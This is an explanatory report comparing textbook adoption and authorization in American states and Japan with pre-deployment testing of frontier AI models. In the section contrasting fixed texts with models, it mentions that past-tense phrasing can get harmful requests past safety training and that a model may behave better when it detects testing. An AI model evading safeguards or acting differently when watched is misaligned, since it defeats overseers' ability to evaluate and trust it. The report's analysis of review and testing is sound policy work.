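# What textbook adoption and authorization boards reveal about pre-deployment review of AI

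## What do textbook boards and AI reviewers have in common?

In textbook review, a government, or people it appoints, examines schoolbooks before pupils use them. Many American states, Japan and most German states do this. *The Mad, Mad World of Textbook Adoption* (2004) traces the American practice to the years after the Civil War, when former Confederate states issued guidelines that favoured their own account of the war. The report is a polemic by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank that wanted the practice abolished. The American and British governments have recently begun something similar with artificial intelligence. Their staff test AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and automated agents, in some cases before the developers release them. It is unsettled who should do this testing, against what standard and with what power to stop a release. Textbook boards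 have long been answering similar questions.

### The basic terms

In the American practice of textbook adoption, a state reviews textbooks and lists those that schools may or should buy. Nineteen states do this, according to *What Role Do States Play in Selecting K-12 Textbooks?*, an article from the National Association of State Boards of Education. The lists vary in how binding they are. A Tennessee district needs a waiver to use an unlisted book, while in Texas the list is only a recommendation.

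An open state has no state-level textbook list, and its districts choose for themselves. The publishing trade calls such states "open territory", as in Book Business' *A Textbook Case*. Colorado's open status is unusually entrenched because its constitution bars both the legislature and the board of education from prescribing textbooks, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Information Request Textbook Adoption Policies*.

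Authorization is a government decision that a book may be used as a textbook. According to Japan's education ministry, MEXT, private publishers write the books, but a book does not qualify as a textbook until the minister authorizes it. Local school boards then pick from the authorized books.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The Trump administration made the company suspend access to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The category has no clear boundary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns "covered frontier models" but leaves federal agencies to decide which models those are.

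An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, the company Scale made DualChem in partnership with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In many evaluations, the tester gives the model a long list of prompts and counts the harmful answers.

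In pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer's product team examines a model before release. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may, but need not, give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for approval regulation, a much stronger form of review in which a frontier model would need official permission. This is the AI proposal closest to Japanese textbook authorization.

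### The shared structure

In all of these systems, a private producer submits a product, an official or appointed body judges it against a written standard, and many people who did not choose it then use it.

This report infers the parallel from the two practices, and people who write about AI review tend to make other comparisons. The Congressional Research Service compares the executive order's approach to the treatment of goods with both civilian and military uses. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, compares AI testing to the crash tests that federal researchers run on cars. Unlike cars, textbooks and AI models both consist largely of language. Informed people disagree about what a good textbook or model looks like, and some of the disagreement is about what the reader ought to hear.

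Parts of the description fit AI loosely. Pupils do not choose their textbooks, whereas people who use a chatbot at home usually chose it. But employees do not choose the chatbot their firm installs, and a hospital patient does not choose the model a criminal uses to help steal their records. The written standard is another loose fit. Japanese publishers must be able to read the ministry's standards, because they write their books to them. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check a verdict against it.

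### Five questions for any system of review

The word "review" covers arrangements with very different amounts of power behind them. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who examines the product?
3. Who decides?
4. What does a refusal do?
5. What happens after approval?

The examiners are distinct from the decider. In Japan, a council examines the book and the minister decides. The Virginia Department of Education (2025) reports that in its own process, committees of teachers and subject specialists examine the book and the state Board of Education decides. Anyone who wants to improperly influence a verdict can therefore target the standard, the examiners or the decider, and protecting only one leaves the other two exposed.

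The consequences of refusal vary the most. In Japan, a refused book cannot be used as a textbook, but in Virginia a local school board can still use one after its own review. The American order on frontier models does not require a licence, so an unfavourable finding could take effect only through persuasion or some other legal power.

After Virginia approves a textbook, the public can still report inaccuracies in it, and the publisher must then contest the reported error or propose a correction. Without such a process, reviewers have to catch every error before approval, which is a lot to expect of them.

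### False passes and false rejections

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. One is a false pass, which means approving a product that should have been refused or sent back for correction, such as a history book full of wrong dates. The other is a false rejection, which means refusing a product that deserved approval. Delaying a good product for a long time also counts as a false rejection, because the people who would have used it go without it in the meantime.

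The statistical terms "Type I error" and "Type II error" are confusing here because these two papers use them inconsistently. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call the approval of a bad product a Type I error, while Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, call it a Type II error.

Drug regulators' mistakes can lead to many deaths, whether they approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one. Carpenter and Ting's example of a false pass is the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004. An epidemiologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, suggested that people's use of Vioxx in place of similar drugs had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Their example of a harmful delay is the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic estimated that this delay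 caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting warn that he had no rigorous method for reaching that number. Evidence about delays is typically weaker because investigators can look for people harmed by a drug, but can only make a statistical guess at how many died because a drug was unavailable.

Stricter review blocks more bad books, but it also blocks more good ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) explains this tradeoff. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer approves 90 of every 100 good books and mistakenly approves 20 of every 100 bad ones. A second reviewer is equally skilled, and the two make mistakes independently. If both must approve, a good book has an 81% chance of getting through (0.9 × 0.9) and a bad one has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, the chances are 99% and 36%.

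| Rule | Good books refused, per 100 | Bad books passed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 20 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 19 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 1 | 36 |
| Two pairs, and one whole pair must approve | 4 | 8 |

Adding the second reviewer with a veto cuts false passes by four-fifths and nearly doubles false rejections. Raising the pass mark for a single reviewer or requiring more committee votes for approval also reduces false passes and increases false rejections.

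The best rule depends partly on how many submissions are bad. With equal numbers of good and bad books, the double veto makes the fewest mistakes of the two-reviewer rules. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are good, it makes 175 mistakes, nearly all of them rejections of good books, against 110 for the lone reviewer and 45 for the lenient pair. But if one false pass does as much harm as a hundred false rejections, the double veto is again the best rule by a wide margin. People who disagree about how strict a review should be therefore often disagree about how many submissions are bad or how much harm a bad one does, and they may not notice which. For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, propose weighting both kinds of error by the harm they do and choosing the standard that minimises the total.

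The last row of the table shows that the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Two separate pairs of reviewers do better than one reviewer on both counts, but they do up to four times the work. Sah and Stiglitz prove that enough layers of this kind would make review perfect, and that only the expense prevents it. Real reviewers who share a training course and a scoring sheet will also tend to miss the same things, so the gain from adding more of them is probably smaller than calculated.

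For AI, the amount of testing that strictness requires can be calculated fairly exactly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is acceptable. Suppose an unacceptable model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model half as often. The regulator would then need 915 answers, all harmless, before approving the model. The requirement rises to 9,204 if the unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and to 92,097 if it does so for one in 10,000. Being strict about rare harms therefore takes a great deal of testing, which delays release unless the tests are cheap.

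Review also affects what firms submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, firms know more about their products than the regulator does, and they consider the likely verdict when deciding whether to submit. A demanding regulator deters firms from submitting the worst products, but cannot reliably identify those just below the standard. Some of the benefit of review therefore does not appear in the record of refusals.

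Reviewers have more reason to fear approving something bad than rejecting something good. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that a bad drug on the market tends to be noticed because it leads to injuries, complaints and lawsuits, while a good drug held back produces no identifiable problem. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said that he could find no case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that there had been more hearings about approvals than his agency could count. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes him to argue that regulators refuse and delay too much. Both papers set out to criticize drug regulation, but the incentive they describe is real. Because pupils don't miss a book that never reached their classroom, textbook boards probably have the same incentive.

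### Capture and gaming

The mistakes described so far are honest ones, but reviewers can also be captured. Officeholders or organised campaigns may control a reviewer's standards or verdicts for their own ends (political capture), or the firms under review may do so (industry capture). One body can face both threats at once. Critics of CAISSI's informal reporting to a White House office, for example, told the Associated Press that they feared both politicised decisions and findings softened to suit the technology companies.

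Gaming a review means raising a product's score without improving what the review is meant to measure, and it doesn't require influence over the reviewer. The Fordham Institute complained that textbook examiners worked from checklists of key words and phrases. If examiners read that way, a publisher can score well by adding the right words to a poor chapter.

### A fixed text and a product that answers back

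The main reason to doubt the comparison is that a textbook is fixed, while an AI model produces new output for each user. An examiner can read a whole textbook, and every pupil will get the same text she read. According to the Fordham Institute, some examiners don't read the whole book, but more time and better staff would fix that. No examiner can read everything a model will produce, because much of it will respond to requests that nobody has made yet.

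The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that results on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in the world, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. It mentions that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Rare failures are also hard to find. Kaur calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without giving one. Unlike a textbook, a model may also behave better when it detects that someone is testing it.

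How much this weakens the comparison depends on the purpose of the review. Textbook examiners have an enormous advantage in finding errors in the product. But reading every page does not show them how a book will affect the pupils who use it, and the Fordham Institute complained in 2004 that hardly anyone tried textbooks out on pupils before approving them. Teachers may also change the text once it reaches a school. According to NASBE's article, even where a district has adopted a book from the state's list, only a third of teachers use it regularly with little or no modification. The others rework it heavily, mix it with other books or write their own lessons, and no state examiner has read the results.

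## How do American states approve textbooks?

In *Required Reading* (Schmidt, 2022), Michael Kirst, the longest-serving president of California's board of education, says that fifty-odd years ago the state picked one textbook for each subject, printed it on a state press and sent it to the districts. Adoption states now publish lists instead, and most of the argument is about what belongs on them and how binding they should be.

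The number of adoption states fell from 22 to 19 in the early 2010s, according to counts by the publishers' trade association that Gewertz (2015) reported in *States Ceding Power Over Classroom Materials*. Indiana dropped state reviews for every subject except reading in 2011, and Arkansas ended its reviews in 2013. The recession had left states with less money for books, and so with less say over which ones districts bought. Publishers were also updating digital materials so often that review panels struggled to keep up. Many districts already wanted more freedom, and they wanted it more once states adopted the Common Core, a shared set of school standards, in 2010 and 2011. There were still 19 adoption states in 2022, along with Washington, D.C., according to Schmidt.

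Boards in these states use their power differently. In March 2026 Alabama's board approved its textbook committee's recommendations on arts books, according to the Alabama State Board of Education's *Resolution to Approve Recommendations of the State Textbook Committee* (2026). The Texas board debates individual products in public and sometimes overrules the officials who advise it.

### The Texas law and its money

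Texas's current system, Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA), is based on a 2023 state law, *H.B. No. 1605*. The law replaced an eight-year review cycle for core subjects with annual reviews. The commissioner of education, who heads the Texas Education Agency, runs the review. The State Board of Education (SBOE), which has 15 elected members, approves the procedure and the scoring sheets and then votes on each product.

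Districts may still buy materials that the board has not approved, but the law gives them reasons not to. A district gets an extra $40 per pupil for using approved materials, as Wiggins (2024) explained in *SBOE initially approves new instructional materials process under HB 1605*, and another $20 if it adopts approved open educational resources, which anyone may copy and adapt. A district with 10,000 pupils could get up to $600,000. The law also protects teachers who use only approved materials and follow them faithfully from discipline over allegations that a lesson broke the state's restrictions on teaching about race and politics, or the constitutional ban on establishing a religion.

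In 2025 the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* added a restriction to these rewards by barring districts from spending their state materials allotment on anything on the board's list of rejected materials. From the 2026–27 school year, districts must also stop using those materials, according to the Texas Education Agency's *SBOE Approved and Proposed Rejected Instructional Materials List* (2025). Districts may still use materials that are not on the approved list, as long as the board has not rejected them.

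The agency that runs the review has a conflict of interest because it also publishes its own courses, under the name Bluebonnet Learning. In November 2025 the board approved 109 courses meant to cover all or part of a subject, and 19 of them were Bluebonnet's. Districts can buy those 19 with the extra $20 as well as the $40. The agency therefore reviews other publishers' courses, competes with those publishers and funds the districts that buy from them. The board's vote is the only check on the agency's recommendations, which can affect its own sales.

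### One product's route through IMRA

The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) sets out 58 steps for an elementary music course entered in the 2026 cycle, and the first 12 take place before the publisher applies. In those steps, agency staff draft the rubric, or scoring sheet, for music and the other fine arts. They revise it after focus groups and public comment, and the board votes on it. Publishers then write or rewrite their materials to fit the rubric.

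Publishers had to apply for Texas's review by October 31, 2025, and could withdraw until January 16, 2026, according to the Texas Education Agency's *IMRA Process Overview*. After that date the review went ahead whether or not the publisher cooperated, and the agency would publish the result. The board can also force a widely used product into the review by majority vote. Under the previous system, publishers who expected a rejection could withdraw more easily. Schmidt found that of the 558 products publishers submitted in 2017, the board approved half and rejected 11%, and publishers withdrew the rest. A low rejection rate in such a system is weak evidence of the quality of the submissions.

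The 2026 list had 529 products. Some board members worried about the number and how little time reviewers would have, but the board approved the list 9 to 1, as Sheffield (2026) reported in *Recap of the January 2026 Texas SBOE meeting*.

The board members who decide on approval also have a large say in who reviews the products. They nominate and rank the people who judge whether a product is suitable, and they can veto applicants for the panels that judge quality or move them up or down the rankings. Once the agency has appointed the reviewers, they may not communicate directly with the publishers, and all feedback between the two groups goes through the agency's online system.

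The reviewers check the music course against the state's standards, the Texas Essential Knowledge and Skills (TEKS), which list what pupils should learn in each subject and grade. For every item on the list, the publisher cites the place in its materials that covers it, and reviewers accept or reject the citation. A fine arts course must cover every item. If reviewers accept the citations for at least 75% of the items, the publisher may write new content to cover the rest. If they accept fewer, the publisher can only ask for a hearing, where it may argue that the reviewers were wrong but may not bring new evidence.

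The quality rubric covers how closely the materials match research on teaching the subject and how well they would work in a classroom, for instance whether they help a teacher follow pupils' progress. On this rubric, the publisher may point out overlooked passages as often as it likes. At the end of the review, it may also submit new content to raise its score on up to a quarter of the indicators.

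The suitability criteria mostly exclude content the state does not want in its classrooms. The Texas State Board of Education's rubric, *Instructional Materials Review and Approval* (2024), prohibits alignment with the Common Core, anything from the 1619 Project (a *New York Times* series that put slavery at the centre of American history) and instruction about human sexuality before fourth grade. It also requires a full mathematics course, for example, to contain evidence that it promotes patriotism, Texas history and free enterprise.

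When a suitability reviewer flags a passage, the flag goes into the record without a vote or any attempt to reach agreement, and the board members receive the whole list. A problem that only one reviewer spots therefore still reaches the board. But the board has to sort the serious objections from the eccentric ones, and with hundreds of products it has little time to do so.

Reviewers also report factual errors, and a publisher must agree to correct them as a condition of approval. Texas residents could comment on the 2026 products from May 1 to August 31, and publishers could propose changes in response. The commissioner then made his recommendations, and in November the board voted. Its members vote twice in one week, on Tuesday as a committee and on Friday as the full board. They have three options:

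| Board's vote | May districts use the product? | What state money can buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Yes | The ordinary materials allotment and the $40 per pupil |
| Take no action | Yes | The ordinary allotment only |
| Reject | No | None |

The "no action" category is useful because it lets the board withhold its endorsement from a mediocre product without taking it away from teachers who already rely on it. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has to treat a mediocre product as either good or harmful.

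After approval, publishers have until March 22, 2027 to submit a final version, and from April to August the agency checks that they have made the changes they promised. Schools can get the product for the 2027–28 school year, nearly two years after the publisher applied. If a publisher later revises the product without the board's permission, the board may remove it from the list.

The Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026) concerned publishers from the previous cycle that failed the check because they had not made the required changes or had introduced new errors while making them. The proposed motion gave them until July 31 at the latest, after which the agency could recommend fines or removal from the list.

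### The November 2026 meeting

When the Texas State Board of Education met on November 17–20, 2026, the commissioner had not recommended any fine arts products. Music educators testified that they relied on some of the products and that having approved materials mattered to them. The board then approved two sets of fine arts materials against the commissioner's advice, according to *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards* (2026), an article on Teach the Vote, a website run by a Texas educators' association.

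The teachers who testified had used the materials in classrooms, and none of IMRA's 58 steps involves testing a product with pupils. Supporters of expert review may still see the board's decision as a lapse, because it let an afternoon of testimony from people who like the products override a year of structured scoring. Only evidence of how well the products teach music could show whether the board corrected two false rejections or made two false passes, and the process does not collect any.

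Members also debated at length what percentage of the standards a product must meet to be approved. The agency's rules for 2026 require 100%, but the 2023 law lets the board set the minimum. The argument for a lower minimum is that if a course misses one standard out of 40, a teacher can cover the gap with a lesson of her own, and rejecting the course might leave her with something worse. But in 2025 the agency told districts that every approved product fully aligned with the standards. If the board lowered the minimum, a superintendent who relied on that statement could no longer be sure that an approved product covered every standard.

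Texas used to avoid the problem by publishing the percentage of standards each product covered, from 50% to 100%. In 2015 an agency official told Gewertz that districts valued the state list because it gave this figure. Districts could decide for themselves how much a gap mattered. Now that $40 per pupil depends on the state's decision, the state needs a cutoff, and a product just below it loses far more than it would have under the old system.

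Publishers whose products the board proposed to reject have until January 4, 2027 to submit revisions. If a publisher responds, reviewers look at the product again and the board takes a final vote in April. Otherwise, the board will put the product on the rejected list early in the year. The previous cycle was slower. In November 2025 the board approved 238 products and proposed to reject 35, and it expected to make final decisions on revised versions of those 35 a year later.

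Rejection need not be permanent, either. In February 2026, a committee of the Texas State Board of Education recommended taking two mathematics courses by the publisher Kiddom off the rejected list, according to the board's *Report of the State Board of Education Committee of the Full Board* (2026). The agency had asked for such removals when the publisher had submitted a revised version.

A publisher revising over Christmas has a further difficulty, because seven of the members who will judge the revisions did not take part in the discussion that prompted them. Democrats won an 8–7 majority on the board in the November elections, their first since 1994, according to *What the SBOE election results mean for Texas educators* (Cave, 2026).

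### California and Florida

California's state board adopts textbooks only for kindergarten to grade 8, and districts choose their own for high school. The state has long checked how books portray people as well as what they teach. The Center for Education Reform's *The Textbook Conundrum* (2001), a pamphlet by opponents of state adoption, describes how the system worked at the time. Panels of scholars checked accuracy, while separate committees of volunteers reviewed "social content", including how books depicted men and women, the mix of ethnic groups and the jobs held by people in the pictures. All printed or illustrated materials had to pass this second review, even those a district bought with its own money. Districts had more freedom on academic content, since they could spend up to 30% of their state textbook funds on books not on the state's list.

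A later law, the FAIR Education Act, added rules on the fair portrayal of people of different religions, sexual orientations and disabilities. The board first applied it to textbooks in 2017. About 500 people, including Hindus, Indian Americans and LGBTQ advocates, asked for fairer treatment in history books at an eight-hour hearing. The board adopted 10 of the 12 history programmes, and 29 of 34 science programmes the following year. California approves most of what it receives, though publishers who know the rules have presumably left out whatever would fail.

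Since 2012, California districts have been able to choose materials that aren't on the state's list if they certify that the materials match the state's standards and if classroom teachers make up a majority of the local reviewers. The district reviews these materials instead of the state, but the state still sets the standards.

Florida also lets districts buy textbooks that aren't on the state list. Districts could always spend half their state textbook money on such books, and a 2013 law let them bypass the list completely by running their own reviews. Two years later, state officials knew of no district that had done so. A 2014 law required school boards to put parents on local review committees and to let parents contest the board's choices.

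Florida can still be much harsher than California at the state level. In April 2022, its education department initially rejected 54 mathematics textbooks, a state record and 41% of those submitted. Its reasons included references to critical race theory and traces of the Common Core. The department gave no specifics at first but later published four examples from the books. A publisher trying to fix a rejected book had much less information than one in Texas, where the agency sends publishers every reviewer's comments.

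### How large states shaped everyone's books

In 1998 California, Texas and Florida accounted for 30% of a school textbook market worth more than $3.3 billion, according to the Center for Education Reform. Writing a textbook costs much the same whether one state buys it or fifty do, so publishers had good reason to write for the big adoption states and sell the same books elsewhere. As a result, pupils in states without an approved list could end up using books that the Texas board had helped to edit.

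In the 2002 Texas adoption, pressure on publishers gave the board influence over passages on which it never voted. The state had set aside nearly $250 million for history and social studies books, and publishers made hundreds of changes in the weeks before the vote, as Manzo (2002) reported in *Texas Board Adopts Scores Of New Textbooks*. One publisher changed the time that glaciers took to move from "millions of years" to "over time" to avoid conflict with a biblical account of creation. Another deleted a statement that the Quran encourages honesty, giving and love. Publishers were supposed to wait for the board's direction before changing anything, but after hearing objections from activists and members of the public, they made changes so quickly that state officials lost track.

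This power depended on the board's ability to shut a publisher out of the state. Texas gave up most of that ability in 2011 by allowing districts to spend state money on unlisted books, and California and Florida followed within two years. The three states still accounted for about a quarter of publishers' revenue in 2020–21, but much of that money no longer depended on a board's vote.

Yet the lists remained influential after the rules loosened. After 2011 the vast majority of Texas districts continued to buy at least some of their materials from the state list, and publishers submitted more products for review than before. An executive at a large publisher told Gewertz that looser rules had not "really changed much for us". Small districts can't easily review textbooks themselves. An official in Millard, a Utah district with 2,900 pupils, said it stuck with the state list because it lacked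 the time and resources for reviews like those of larger districts. Even Long Beach, a California district with 85,000 pupils, chose only listed books after using its new freedom to look at others.

Texas has since regained some of its leverage through the $40 and the ban on rejected materials, but it is less clear that this will change books in other states. The Texas rubric prohibits alignment with the Common Core, so a publisher that also sells to states with Common Core standards probably needs a separate Texas edition. If so, the state's demands will mostly affect books sold in Texas.

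### A reviewer with no power to refuse

Districts that don't want to rely on a state can turn to private reviewers. When the Common Core arrived, publishers offered districts many new products, and some districts sought help from Learning List, a Texas company, or EdReports, a nonprofit funded by foundation grants.

EdReports originally reviewed products in stages that it called gateways. Its reviewers first checked whether a product matched the standards, and if it fell short, they did not go on to judge how easy it was to teach from. This saved effort on products that few districts should want, but a district already using a failed product learned little about its other strengths and weaknesses. Texas reviewers score standards, quality and suitability in the same cycle, which takes more work but gives districts more information.

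EdReports cannot ban a book or withhold a subsidy. A poor review hurts a publisher only if districts and states pay attention to it, and a publisher that disagrees can keep selling the book.

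## How do Japan and Germany authorize textbooks?

Japanese schools must teach from authorized textbooks, according to Mitani's *Japan's History Textbook System*, so publishers there can't ignore a bad review as they could one from EdReports. Teachers may add other materials, but the education ministry expects them to follow the textbook's order and content. In Germany, each of the 16 states decides whether to authorize textbooks. Some have experts read every book, and others leave the judgement to teachers.

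### Writing to the ministry's standards

The process in Japan starts with the Courses of Study, national guidelines on what a textbook in each subject should cover and roughly how long it should be. Mitani, a historian who writes school textbooks, describes how a publisher then prepares a history book. It forms a committee of university historians, schoolteachers and two or three of its own staff, who settle the table of contents, share out the chapters and meet about ten times. After a little over a year, the publisher prints and binds the draft and applies to the education ministry for authorization, about two years before pupils will use the book. By then it has paid for most of the work, which gives it a strong reason to accept whatever changes the ministry wants.

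The Japanese foreign ministry's *Textbook Examination Procedure*, an older English summary, groups the standards under scope, selection and accuracy. On scope, a book must include everything in the Courses of Study and keep extra material separate from the main text. On selection, it must treat politics and religion impartially and may not give one-sided views "without adequate safeguards". On accuracy, it must be free of errors, contradictions and anything pupils are likely to misunderstand. Examiners can apply the ban on errors fairly consistently, but honest examiners could easily disagree about what safeguards a one-sided view needs. Mitani thinks these "fussy standards" make the books dull but also make the procedure fair.

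In 2012 the cabinet described the system's aim more modestly. In reply to a question in parliament, it said that reviewers basically point out clear errors and seriously unbalanced passages, judged against the scholarship of the day. Kawasaki City's *教科用図書採択について*, a briefing on textbook selection, quotes the reply.

### The specialists and the council

Japan's education ministry has posts for 55 textbook specialists, 12 of whom coordinate the work in their subjects, according to MEXT's *教科書調査官について* (2023), a note on their duties. The ministry picks these full-time officials for their university teaching or similar experience. They examine each book, sometimes with help from outside experts, and prepare the papers for the Textbook Authorization Research Council. The council's members are university professors and schoolteachers, and the minister rarely overturns their advice.

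The council's rules appear in MEXT's *（改正案）教科用図書検定審査要項* (2020). They turn on the number of defects, meaning passages that break the standards. The specialists can propose three verdicts:

- **Pass**, if the book has no defects.
- **Fail**, if it has at least 100 defects per 100 pages, or a flaw in its structure or across a whole chapter that revision could hardly fix.
- **Withhold the decision**, in every other case, so that the publisher can revise the book.

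Nearly every book falls into the last group. On September 29, 2025, the council's geography panel considered three atlases with 2, 4 and 5 defects and three geography books with 27, 39 and 73. MEXT's *判定案* (2026), the published draft verdicts, records that the specialists proposed withholding the decision on all six. All six later passed.

A book has to draw far more opinions, or formal requests for revision, than average to fail on the count alone. Reviewers issued 6,470 opinions on 236 general-subject books in the round that ended in March 2025, according to Asia News Network's *More Japanese textbooks warn about risks of generative AI*. Jiji Press' *ほぼすべてにQRコード 生成AI、情報モラル記述* (2025) puts the average length of those books at 321 pages. That is between 8 and 9 opinions per 100 pages, and a publisher whose book drew ten times that rate could still get the chance to revise it.

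### Opinions, revisions and appeals

The written opinions are short. Each entry in MEXT's *検定意見書* (2025), a set of opinions on geography books, gives the page, the passage, the relevant clause of the standards and a reason of about one line. One publisher received six opinions. For example, the reviewers thought that pupils might misread a map symbol for a footbridge and would struggle with a graph of Chinese contract workers in Africa because of its key.

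A specialist also explains the opinions to the publisher in conversation, because a remark that pupils may misunderstand a passage leaves open what wording would satisfy the reviewers. Since fiscal 1991 the ministry has put the papers from each round on display. Kagawa Prefecture's *教科用図書検定結果の公開について* (2025) lists the submitted drafts, the opinions, the draft verdicts, the publishers' tables of revisions and summaries of meetings. It lists no record of the spoken explanations, so outsiders can see what a publisher changed but not always how strongly anyone pressed for the change.

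Most publishers respond with a table of revisions. If the changes fall short but look fixable, the council can pause the review and let the publisher try again. A publisher that disagrees with an opinion can file an objection, and one whose book is about to fail receives the reasons in advance and can rebut them. In both cases, the same small staff of ministry specialists that raised the problem drafts the ruling for the council, which may decide otherwise.

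Objections are rare. Mitani says this is because most opinions concern factual errors, spelling or unclear wording, which few authors would want to defend. Publishers may also be reluctant to quarrel with specialists who will examine their next book.

A publisher may revise a failed book and submit it again. A junior high school history book linked to the Japanese Society for History Textbook Reform, a nationalist group, passed this way in 2021, as Jiji Press' *「公共」「歴史総合」初検定 新科目の高校教科書* (2021) reported. A resubmitted book can also fail again, as a junior high technology book did in 2025 after failing in 2024.

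### Almost every book passes

Publishers submitted 224 high school books in the round that ended in March 2026, and 220 passed, according to MEXT's *令和７年度教科用図書検定結果の概要* (2026), a summary of the results. In the five fiscal years before that, 1,115 of 1,122 books passed, not counting resubmissions, and publishers withdrew some of the other seven, according to MEXT's *教科書検定実施結果* (2025).

Pass rates were similarly high in 1997, when the Japan Times reported that the ministry had approved 358 of 365 high school books, with an average of 30 opinions on each. For the latest round, Jiji Press' *High School Textbooks to Take Up Various Aspects of Generative AI* reported 4,300 opinions in total.

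| Results announced | Books approved | Opinions per book |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | 358 | About 30 |
| March 2021 (general subjects) | 248 | About 38 |
| March 2025 (general subjects) | 236 | About 27 |
| March 2026 | 220 | About 19 |

The ministry therefore influences textbooks mostly through the opinions. The 2021 books, the first for a new curriculum with several new subjects, drew about one and a half times as many opinions per book as those of five years before. Jiji Press attributes the fall in opinions in 2026 to publishers that kept the structure of their previous books. A publisher that wants an easy review thus has good reason to submit something close to what passed last time.

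All four books that failed Japan's review in March 2026 were history books. One was almost identical to a junior high school book that had passed in fiscal 2023 (MEXT, 2026). The law requires high schools to build on what pupils learned in junior high, so the education ministry found a grave defect in the book's basic structure. The earlier approval did not help, because a text that suits junior high pupils can be wrong for high school pupils.

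### Who chooses among the authorized books

In Japan, public elementary and junior high schools are grouped into selection districts (582 in 2011), and every school in a district uses the same book for a given subject. Teachers study the candidate books, and a council chooses among them. High schools and private schools usually choose their own books, though the board of education has legal authority over the choice for public high schools.

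In Osaka, the prefectural board uses that authority to check the ministry's work. Its staff examined all 253 high school books the ministry had approved in March 2025, according to Osaka Prefecture's *令和６年度検定合格高等学校用教科用図書の調査研究結果について* (2025). They could mark a book as one the board would refuse even if a school chose it, or accept only with extra teaching materials. They marked none, and found no lesser faults worth reporting to the ministry. Either the ministry had caught everything that mattered to Osaka, or a second review by people with similar training adds little.

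MEXT explains that boards and schools report how many copies they need, and the minister tells each publisher how many to produce. The national government pays for the books in elementary and junior high schools and fixes the price. In 2011 a junior high history book cost ¥694, less than half the usual price of a comparable book. A publisher can therefore compete only on the book itself and on its relations with the people who choose. MEXT's *教科書採択における公正確保の徹底等について（通知）* (2024) records that one publisher had given some of those people free meals.

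Most textbooks go through authorization again every four years. In between, publishers can correct them with the ministry's approval, and the minister can recommend corrections. From June 2026, the law also allows official textbooks to be digital, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Makes Digital Textbooks Official* (2026).

### The Ienaga lawsuits

The historian Saburō Ienaga spent 32 years in court testing the limits of the ministry's power over textbooks. He had written a high school textbook, *Shin Nihonshi* (New Japanese History). In the early 1960s the ministry refused one draft and approved the next only after requiring many changes. Among other things, officials complained that the book's pictures dwelt on the dark side of the Second World War, such as air raids and disabled veterans. Ienaga sued for damages in 1965, arguing that authorization was censorship, which Japan's constitution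 forbids.

He brought a second suit in 1967, after the ministry refused revisions that would have restored some of his earlier wording. In 1970 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the ministry had judged his ideas as well as his accuracy, and that doing so through authorization was unconstitutional. The Tokyo High Court upheld the result in 1975 on the narrower ground that the ministry had acted inconsistently. But in 1982 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the curriculum had since changed, and in 1989 the High Court dismissed it without deciding who had been right about the text.

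The Supreme Court settled the constitutional question in March 1993, when it rejected Ienaga's first suit. It held that authorization is not censorship, because an author whose textbook fails can still sell it as an ordinary book. The court also left the minister wide discretion over textbook contents, but held that a decision is unlawful if it rests on a council error too serious to overlook, for instance about what scholars had established at the time.

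Ienaga's third suit, from 1984, is an example of such an error. The ministry had ordered him to delete a passage on Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that killed thousands of prisoners in medical and biological experiments in China. Officials argued that it was too early to cover the subject in a textbook because reliable research did not yet exist. In August 1997 the Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful because enough research had existed to support the main facts. Lower courts had already ruled against the ministry on three other passages, two of them about the Japanese army's conduct in Nanjing. Ienaga received ¥400,000 in damages. The Supreme Court upheld other demands by the ministry, including one about his explanation of civilian deaths in the Battle of Okinawa.

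So a Japanese author can win by showing that the ministry got the scholarship wrong, but is unlikely to win a dispute about emphasis. In 1997 the ministry objected to a passage that criticised Japan's foreign aid, and the approved version contained only praise. An author would have struggled to challenge this change under the Supreme Court's test because no fact was in dispute.

Mitani reports that the ministry made more restrained demands after the rulings. This suggests that the rulings mattered more as a warning than as a remedy, since the pupils who had used the altered books were adults by 1997. Some lawyers remain dissatisfied with the authorization procedure itself. *教科書検定手続と行政手続法* (2010), an article in Okayama University's law journal, sets out to show where the procedure conflicts with the principles of Japan's general law on administrative procedure.

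### Why Germany has sixteen systems
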